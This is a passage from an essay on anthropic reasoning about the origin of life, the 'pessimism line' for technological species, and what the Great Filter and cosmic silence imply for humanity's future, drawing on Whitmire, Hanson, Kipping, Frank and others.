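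Whitmire's closest analogy is with conception. Suppose that a couple has an 85% chance of conceiving in a year without contraception and a 1% chance with it, and that both kinds of couple are equally common. Given that you exist, there is a 99% chance that your parents didn't use contraception. This is correct because both kinds of couple live in the same world and one kind has nearly all the children. Whitmire's question about abiogenesis, however, is whether it is generally easy or generally hard on Earth-like planets. If it is hard on all of them, every observer comes from a planet where it was hard.

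He is right that our existence can be evidence. It refutes the theory that an asteroid destroyed all life on Earth a million years ago, because we couldn't be here if that theory were true. But a low f_bt only makes people like us rare, so we could still be here if it were low.

Philosophers have had much the same argument about whether the laws of physics look designed for life. A common example is a prisoner who survives a firing squad. He could never have observed his own death, yet he has good reason to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. Weisberg (2005), in *Firing squads and fine-tuning*, argues against Elliott Sober that a selection effect need not make an observation uninformative, and that whether it does depends on what we treat as background information. The example helps Whitmire less than it seems to, because the prisoner could be identified before anyone fired, whereas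 we single out Earth only because life began here.

### Counting observers

The self-indication assumption would justify Whitmire's method. It holds that your existence favours theories with more observers, in proportion to their number. For a fixed number of planets, the chance that one particular planet gets life is proportional to the expected number of planets with life, so weighting theories by either quantity has the same effect. Whitmire calls self-indication controversial and mentions it only as possible extra support, but his calculation already relies on something equivalent.

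The principle also allows much stronger conclusions than his 91%. If "hard" means a chance of 10^-22 instead of just under 1/10, the evidence favours easy abiogenesis by 10^22 to one instead of ten to one. Brewer and colleagues show that if every power of ten gets equal weight for the chance of life per site, and the results are then weighted by the number of observers, the probability that the chance exceeds one in a thousand is 99.9%. Alice could work this out in a prison cell without ever having seen the sky. Philosophers call this the "presumptuous philosopher" problem, and Brewer and colleagues include the factor of 1/M in their formula to prevent it.

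Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, sees it as an advantage that the predictions barely depend on anyone's prior guess. But it is hard to believe that we could answer a question about prebiotic chemistry by noticing that we exist.

### Baak and Snoek's lower limit

Baak and Snoek accept Whitmire's premise and use it to turn the pessimism line into a statistical limit. They take n to be the expected number of civilizations now active in the observable universe, ours included. By the Poisson formula, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−n). They then find the value of n at which even one civilization would be a one-in-twenty event:

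1 − e^(−n) = 0.05

e^(−n) = 0.95

n = −ln 0.95 = 0.051

They count any theory that predicts a smaller n as excluded at 95% confidence. Scaling by the number of stars gives a limit of 8 × 10^-13 for the Galaxy. They also use Frank and Sullivan's lower threshold of 2.5 × 10^-24 as a limit on f_bt at 99% confidence, since A is 0.01 there.

To see what difference the limit makes, Baak and Snoek rebuilt the distribution of Sandberg, Drexler and Ord. They count us as alone in the observable universe when n is below 1, which happens in 26% of cases in their version, compared with 38% in the original. When they remove every case where n is below 0.051, the share drops to 2.4%. The share for the Galaxy drops only from 48% to 32%. The figure for the observable universe falls so far because about 24 of the 26 percentage points were below the cut-off, in the long tail where abiogenesis is extraordinarily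 rare.

Baak and Snoek acknowledge that all this depends on our existence being informative. It also depends on counting only the observable universe. If the evidence is only that somebody exists somewhere, and the whole universe is 10^78 times larger than the observable part, the cut-off falls by the same factor and most of the tail remains.

Counting only active civilizations causes a similar problem. If civilizations last ten thousand years, as in Sullivan's example, only one in a million is active at a given moment, so for n to exceed 0.051, more than 50,000 must have arisen. We would have learned this merely from being here now. But anyone who asks the question does so while their own civilization is active, so we can't treat the present as a random moment, just as we can't treat Earth as a random planet.

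### Why 42% and not 63%?

We can see where the two figures for n = 1 come from by imagining a thousand reruns of the observable universe. About 368 are empty, 368 have one civilization, 184 have two, and 80 have more than two. Of the 632 that aren't empty, 264 (42%) have at least two civilizations, which is Baak and Snoek's figure. But the thousand reruns contain about a thousand civilizations, and only 368 of those are alone. The other 632 share their universe with at least one other civilization, which gives the 63% we get by taking Earth as given.

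Whitmire's premise is about a particular planet, so 63% would fit it better. A universe with three civilizations is three times as likely as a universe with one to include a civilization on that planet.

The choice of n = 1 is weaker than either calculation. Baak and Snoek adopt it as a baseline because we have observed one civilization. But we have searched almost none of the observable universe, so we know only that there is at least one. The probability of at least one civilization keeps rising as n grows, rather than peaking at n = 1.

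### Cutting off low values or weighting them

Balbi and Lingam use the same kind of evidence, that at least one planet has life, but combine it with a prior instead of imposing a cut-off. They consider p, the chance that life arises on a habitable planet in our Galaxy, and allow it to be as low as 10^-15. For ten million habitable planets, they find the value that p exceeds with 95% probability:

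| Prior | Before the evidence | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist: all values of p equally likely | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| Agnostic: every power of ten equally likely | 5.4 × 10^-15 | 1.0 × 10^-7 |
| Pessimist: low values strongly favoured | 1.0 × 10^-15 | 2.5 × 10^-15 |

Only the agnostic learns much from our existence. At the pessimist's final bound, the expected number of living planets in the Galaxy is 2.5 × 10^-8, about two million times below the cut-off of 0.051 in Baak and Snoek's rule. Applied to the same ten million planets, the rule would therefore exclude values that the pessimist still finds credible after considering the evidence.

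The agnostic's bound also rises as habitable planets become rarer, to 5.5 × 10^-5 for ten thousand planets and 0.015 for ten. The evidence constrains the number of planets multiplied by the chance on each, so the bound on that chance is higher when there are fewer planets. Baak and Snoek's limit works the same way, and they point out that it applies to the total over all kinds of planet. Planets like Earth could account for the whole total, with f_bt zero on every other kind.

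We can now return to the prior that spreads belief evenly over the powers of ten from 1 down to 10^-100, which gave a 22% chance that f_bt is above the pessimism line. How far our existence raises that figure depends on what we take it to tell us:

| What our existence tells us | Chance that f_bt is above the line |
|---|---|
| Nothing about f_bt | 22% |
| Somebody exists in a universe 10^78 times the size of the observable part | 22% |
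| Somebody exists in a universe ten billion times the size of the observable part | 68% |
| Somebody exists in a universe no larger than the observable part | 98% |
| This particular planet has somebody, with no allowance for selection | almost 100% |

Without the self-indication assumption, our existence is strong evidence that f_bt is above the line only if the universe extends little further than we can see. Nobody can check this directly, but if Totani is right about inflation, the universe probably extends much further.

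## What does the line imply for the Great Filter?

If f_bt is far above the pessimism line, the observable universe has produced many technological species, and it is puzzling that astronomers have found no trace of any of them. The economist Robin Hanson built an argument on this puzzle in *The Great Filter* (1998), which lists nine steps from lifeless matter to a civilization that spreads through the universe. The first is a suitable star system, and the next six are the biological stages that Häggström later cited against Frank, from self-copying molecules to tool-using animals with big brains. Humanity today is the eighth step, and the spread through space is the ninth.

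Hanson expected some civilizations to spread because life on Earth has moved into nearly every niche it could reach. A few emigrants would be enough to start the process, even if most people preferred to stay home. The emigrants would change what they settled, for instance by surrounding stars with solar collectors. But lifeless physical processes account very well for the stars and galaxies we see. Hanson concluded that at least one of the steps to such a civilization is much less likely than it looks, and he called the whole obstacle the Great Filter.

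The filter may be behind us, for example if the origin of life is the improbable step. Or it may be ahead, in which case many species have reached our level and nearly all of them have got no further. The easier it is to reach our level, the more likely it is that the filter is ahead, and the lower our chances of getting further.

In an appendix, Hanson calculated that the chance of a star producing such an expansion can't be much more than one divided by the number of visible stars, or about 10^-22. This is close to the pessimism line, which comes from the same division. But unlike the pessimism line, Hanson's figure is a limit supported by observation, because we would expect to have noticed such an expansion and we see none.

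He also showed how ordinary-looking odds could multiply to produce a filter of this size. Suppose there are eleven hurdles: a suitable planet, nine hard steps in biology, and surviving the present. If one candidate in a hundred clears each hurdle, the combined chance is 10^-22. Among 10^22 stars, about 100 civilizations would reach our level, and one would expand.

### Three values of f_bt

Häggström used Hanson's argument against Frank in 2016. Let q be the chance that a civilization at humanity's present level goes on to become one visible across cosmic distances. The expected number of visible civilizations is then

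N_ast × f_bt × q

and since we see none, it can't be large. By the Poisson formula, even an expected number of 3 would leave only a 5% chance of an empty sky. Taking 1 as a rough limit, and 4 × 10^21 planets, we can see what different values of f_bt imply for q:

- If f_bt is 10^-30, we should expect about four billionths of a species. The early steps explain the silence completely, and q could be anything up to 1.
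- If f_bt is 10^-20, about 40 species have arisen, so q must be below roughly 1 in 40.
- If f_bt is 10^-12, about 4 billion species have arisen, so q must be below roughly 1 in 4 billion.

The limit on q is therefore the pessimism line divided by f_bt. The silence is evidence about our future only if f_bt is above the line, where each tenfold increase in f_bt lowers the limit on q tenfold. At most about one of the 400 billion civilizations in Frank's newspaper example can have become visible.

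The discovery that planets are common implies a stronger total filter. If habitable-zone planets had turned out to be a million times rarer, an f_bt of 10^-20 would give an expected 0.00004 species, and the silence would need no further explanation. With the actual count, the same f_bt gives 40 species, and we have to explain what became of them. Common planets rule out the first step on Hanson's list as the main obstacle, so the other steps must account for more of the filter. But the number of planets can't show how much of the filter is in biology and how much is in the future.

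### Which civilizations could we have seen?

The limit of 1 assumes that we would have noticed an expanding civilization anywhere in the observable universe. Hanson was more careful in his essay and counted only civilizations that began early enough and near enough to affect what we see. We see distant galaxies as they were billions of years ago. If no civilization could have started expanding until 6.5 billion years ago, which is a cautious date, then we see less than 1% of the observable universe's volume as it was after that date.

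Fast expansion makes civilizations even harder to observe before they arrive. If we ignore the expansion of space, light from a civilization setting out a billion light-years away would reach us after a billion years. At 90% of the speed of light, its ships would arrive only about 110 million years later. At a tenth of the speed of light, we would have nine billion years to see it coming. An empty sky is therefore good evidence against slow, conspicuous expansion, but much weaker evidence against fast expansion. If a fast civilization's light had reached us, its ships would probably have arrived too, and we would not be here to see it.

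In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), Hanson, Martin and colleagues built a model around this effect. "Loud" civilizations expand quickly, last a long time and visibly change the regions they control, and "quiet" ones fail to do at least one of these things. The model's three parameters are how often loud civilizations appear, how fast they spread and how steeply the chance of their appearing rises with time.

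The third parameter comes from Carter's hard steps. If evolution needs six of these steps, doubling the time available multiplies the chance of completing them all by 2^6, or 64. Most intelligent life should then appear far in the future, around small stars that last many times longer than the Sun, so humanity looks surprisingly early. Hanson and colleagues explain our early date by arguing that if loud civilizations will soon fill the universe, species like ours can arise only before they do.

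In this model, loud civilizations appear about once per million galaxies, spread at more than half the speed of light, and already control 40 to 50% of the universe. We would meet one 200 million to two billion years from now. The paper counts nearly a trillion galaxies in the observable universe, including small ones, so about a million loud civilizations would arise there rather than just one.

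That estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. Hanson and colleagues assume that humanity has some chance of becoming loud, and that our date is typical of when loud civilizations begin. Our date looks much less surprising if planets around small stars are almost never habitable. Mills and colleagues dispute the hard steps altogether.

The astronomer David Kipping makes a simpler calculation, without hard steps, in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026). He imagines something that copies itself and spreads, such as a self-reproducing probe. He needs only the rate at which galaxies launch such things, their speed, and the earliest possible launch date. A galaxy counts as filled once it has launched a wave of probes or a wave has reached it, and it stays filled.

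Kipping sets the earliest launch at 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, which allows as much time as Earth took to produce us. At a tenth of the speed of light, waves would have filled half the universe by now if one galaxy in a million, or one star in 10^17, had ever launched one. Near the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion, or one star in 10^20, would be enough. His more cautious starting date, 6.5 billion years ago, also allows for the age of the oldest known rocky planets and raises the requirement for the slower waves to one galaxy in 240,000.

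(Kipping's galaxies average about 10^11 stars and Hanson's about 10^8, so their figures "per million galaxies" are not directly comparable.)

With Frank and Sullivan's 2 × 10^22 stars, Kipping's figures mean that about 200,000 slow launches or 200 fast ones would have half filled the universe. Hanson's total is far above 200 because most of his civilizations start late and have had less time to spread. If we replace the limit of 1 with these larger numbers, the three cases look different:

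| f_bt | Highest q if 1 civilization can have expanded | If 200 can (Kipping, near light speed) | If a million can (Hanson and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-30 | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| 10^-20 | 1 in 40 | no limit | no limit |
| 10^-12 | 1 in 4 billion | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 4,000 |

If the probability that technology arises on a habitable-zone planet is 10^-20, all 40 species could have expanded without our knowing. If it is 10^-12, the filter ahead of us is still severe, but perhaps a million times weaker than the simple formula suggests.

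Even Kipping's numbers are not strict limits. We could live in the empty half of a half-full universe, and even in one that was 99.9% full, observers like us would be in one of the remaining gaps, by the same selection effect that weakens the argument from our own existence. Kipping accepts this and adds that the self-indication assumption, which favours theories with more observers, would favour a universe about 63% full, since an emptier one would have few civilizations and a fuller one would have little room for new ones. His figures therefore limit q only if we assume that our galaxy is not a rare survivor.

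### Quiet civilizations

None of these calculations limits the number of civilizations that stay at home. Frank thinks astronomers have hardly begun to look for them. In a 2023 book for general readers, he argues that the absence of aliens on Earth, which Fermi asked about, is not evidence about life on distant planets. Over the next few decades, telescopes could search the atmospheres of such planets for industrial pollution and their night sides for artificial light.

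Hanson objects that Frank is thinking only of civilizations much like ours, living on the surface of a planet. A "loud" civilization, one that had spent millions of years rebuilding galaxies, would be far easier to notice, and we have good evidence that there is none nearby. If loud civilizations grow out of quiet ones, this also affects our chances of finding quiet ones. Hanson and colleagues calculate that, for even one other quiet civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy, fewer than about one in 10,000 can become loud. For one to be active there now, fewer than about one in ten million can become loud, even if quiet civilizations last a million years on average.

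So Frank may be right that the search has barely started, but detecting technology close to home would be bad news for anyone who hopes humanity will spread to the stars. Detecting microbes would not be bad news in the same way, because technology could be rare even if life is common.

### Frank's use of the line

At the end of their paper, Frank and Sullivan use the line for a different purpose. They argue that if A is above 100, technological species have arisen often enough for their histories to form a meaningful statistical sample. They add that if A is above 1,000, it is reasonable to think that others have already altered their planets in something like the way we have altered ours. On their count of planets, an A above 1,000 requires an f_bt above 2.5 × 10^-19, a thousand times the pessimism line.

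In *Earth as a Hybrid Planet* (2017), Frank and his co-authors went further and called humanity's situation "likely not unique". They reasoned that the laws of thermodynamics hold on every planet, so any civilization that uses a lot of energy must disturb its surroundings. That is a good reason to expect similar problems wherever similar civilizations exist, but it is not a reason to think that any do.

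Frank and his colleagues then modelled what might happen to such civilizations. In their 2018 equations, using resources lets a population grow but also damages its planet, which makes further growth harder. In one outcome, which the University of Rochester's account calls a die-off, the population overshoots and then settles at a fraction of its peak. Frank compared this to losing seven out of every ten people you know, and doubted that a complex civilization could survive it. In another outcome, the population switches to resources that do less damage, and both it and the temperature level off. In a third, the population collapses. Frank told Scientific American that the models describe average behaviour and don't predict the history of any particular planet.

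The models would work equally well if no other civilization had ever existed, because nobody has observed the fate of an alien civilization to test them against. A large A would mean that a real average lifetime exists, but it wouldn't help us measure that lifetime.

*Triggering A Climate Change Dominated "Anthropocene"* (2021), a later paper on the same kind of model, suggests that planetary crises could be one form of the Great Filter if they prove fatal. That is possible, but the 2018 models produce stable civilizations as well as collapses. If half of all civilizations survived, the crises would reduce their number only by a factor of two. At an f_bt of 10^-12, the reduction would have to be a factor of 4,000 even in the most generous column of the table.

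### What does the silence say about our future?

The three worked cases treat f_bt as known. It isn't, so the silence could lower our estimate of f_bt, of q, or of both, by amounts that depend on what we believed beforehand.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Where Are They?* (2008) that discovering life elsewhere would be bad news, because it would suggest that the filter is not in the early steps. Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, tested this argument with Bayes' theorem. They split f_bt into r, the chance that a planet produces simple life, and s, the chance that simple life leads to a civilization like ours. They then asked how finding life on one other planet would change the expected value of q, given the silence. (They use the simple version, in which we would have noticed an expanding civilization anywhere,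 and they don't count our own existence as evidence.)

They first let r, s and q vary independently, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. Discovering life then lowers q, as Bostrom said it would. But this prior treats extremely small chances as almost impossible, so they also tried giving equal weight to every power of ten from 1 down to 10^-100. Finding life lowers q under this prior too. With 4 × 10^21 planets, finding microbes would lower the expected value of q by only about a sixth, while finding another civilization at our level would lower it by a factor of more than 10^18.

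The result reverses if r, s and q are always equal. Verendel and Häggström consider this case because some universes may be generally good at producing complexity and others generally bad, so that finding life would be a hopeful sign for every later step too. They think perfect equality is too extreme, but show that a slightly looser version gives the same result. Finding microbes would then raise the expected q about a hundredfold, but only to around one in 30 million, because three equal numbers whose product is no more than 2.5 × 10^-22 can't be much above 6 × 10^-8 each.

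Sandberg and colleagues reach a more comforting conclusion, that the silence is "only very weak evidence" about whether we will soon go extinct. When we learn that a product is small, we should mostly lower our estimate of the factor we knew least about. In their model, that factor is the origin of life, since the lifetime of civilizations is uncertain by only about eight powers of ten. After they take into account that nobody has settled our part of the Galaxy, their median estimate for the fraction of suitable planets with life falls from 0.64 to 3 × 10^-38, while their median lifetime for a civilization stays at about a million years.

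To see why in a simpler case, suppose f_bt could lie anywhere across 100 powers of ten, but q only across seven. The silence then raises the probability of the lowest value of q relative to the highest by just 9%, because nearly all the adjustment falls on f_bt. Sandberg and colleagues say the conclusion would fail if the uncertainty about the past steps were less than about seven powers of ten, or if the chance that a civilization becomes detectable were itself radically uncertain.

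Verendel and Häggström's second prior does make the future that uncertain, since it allows q to be as low as 10^-100. It is hard to see how disasters could make q so small. They would have to destroy almost every civilization, whatever its biology or politics, whereas a chemical search through random sequences can easily have a 10^-50 chance of success. Hanson thought it possible, though unlikely, that only one world in a million at our stage avoids war or ecological ruin, and even that would leave most of his filter unexplained.

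A physical barrier would be more reliable. If travel between the stars is impossible in practice, q is close to zero for everyone. That need not mean extinction, since civilizations may live long and comfortable lives at home. Sandberg and colleagues point out that a filter in our past does not make us safe, so a high q would not guarantee survival either.

Their reassurance also depends on our not knowing f_bt. If biologists showed that f_bt was around 10^-12, the origin of life could no longer explain the silence, and q would have to be small. If Frank's confidence that f_bt is far above the line were justified, we would lose the best reason for thinking that we can infer little about our future from the silence.
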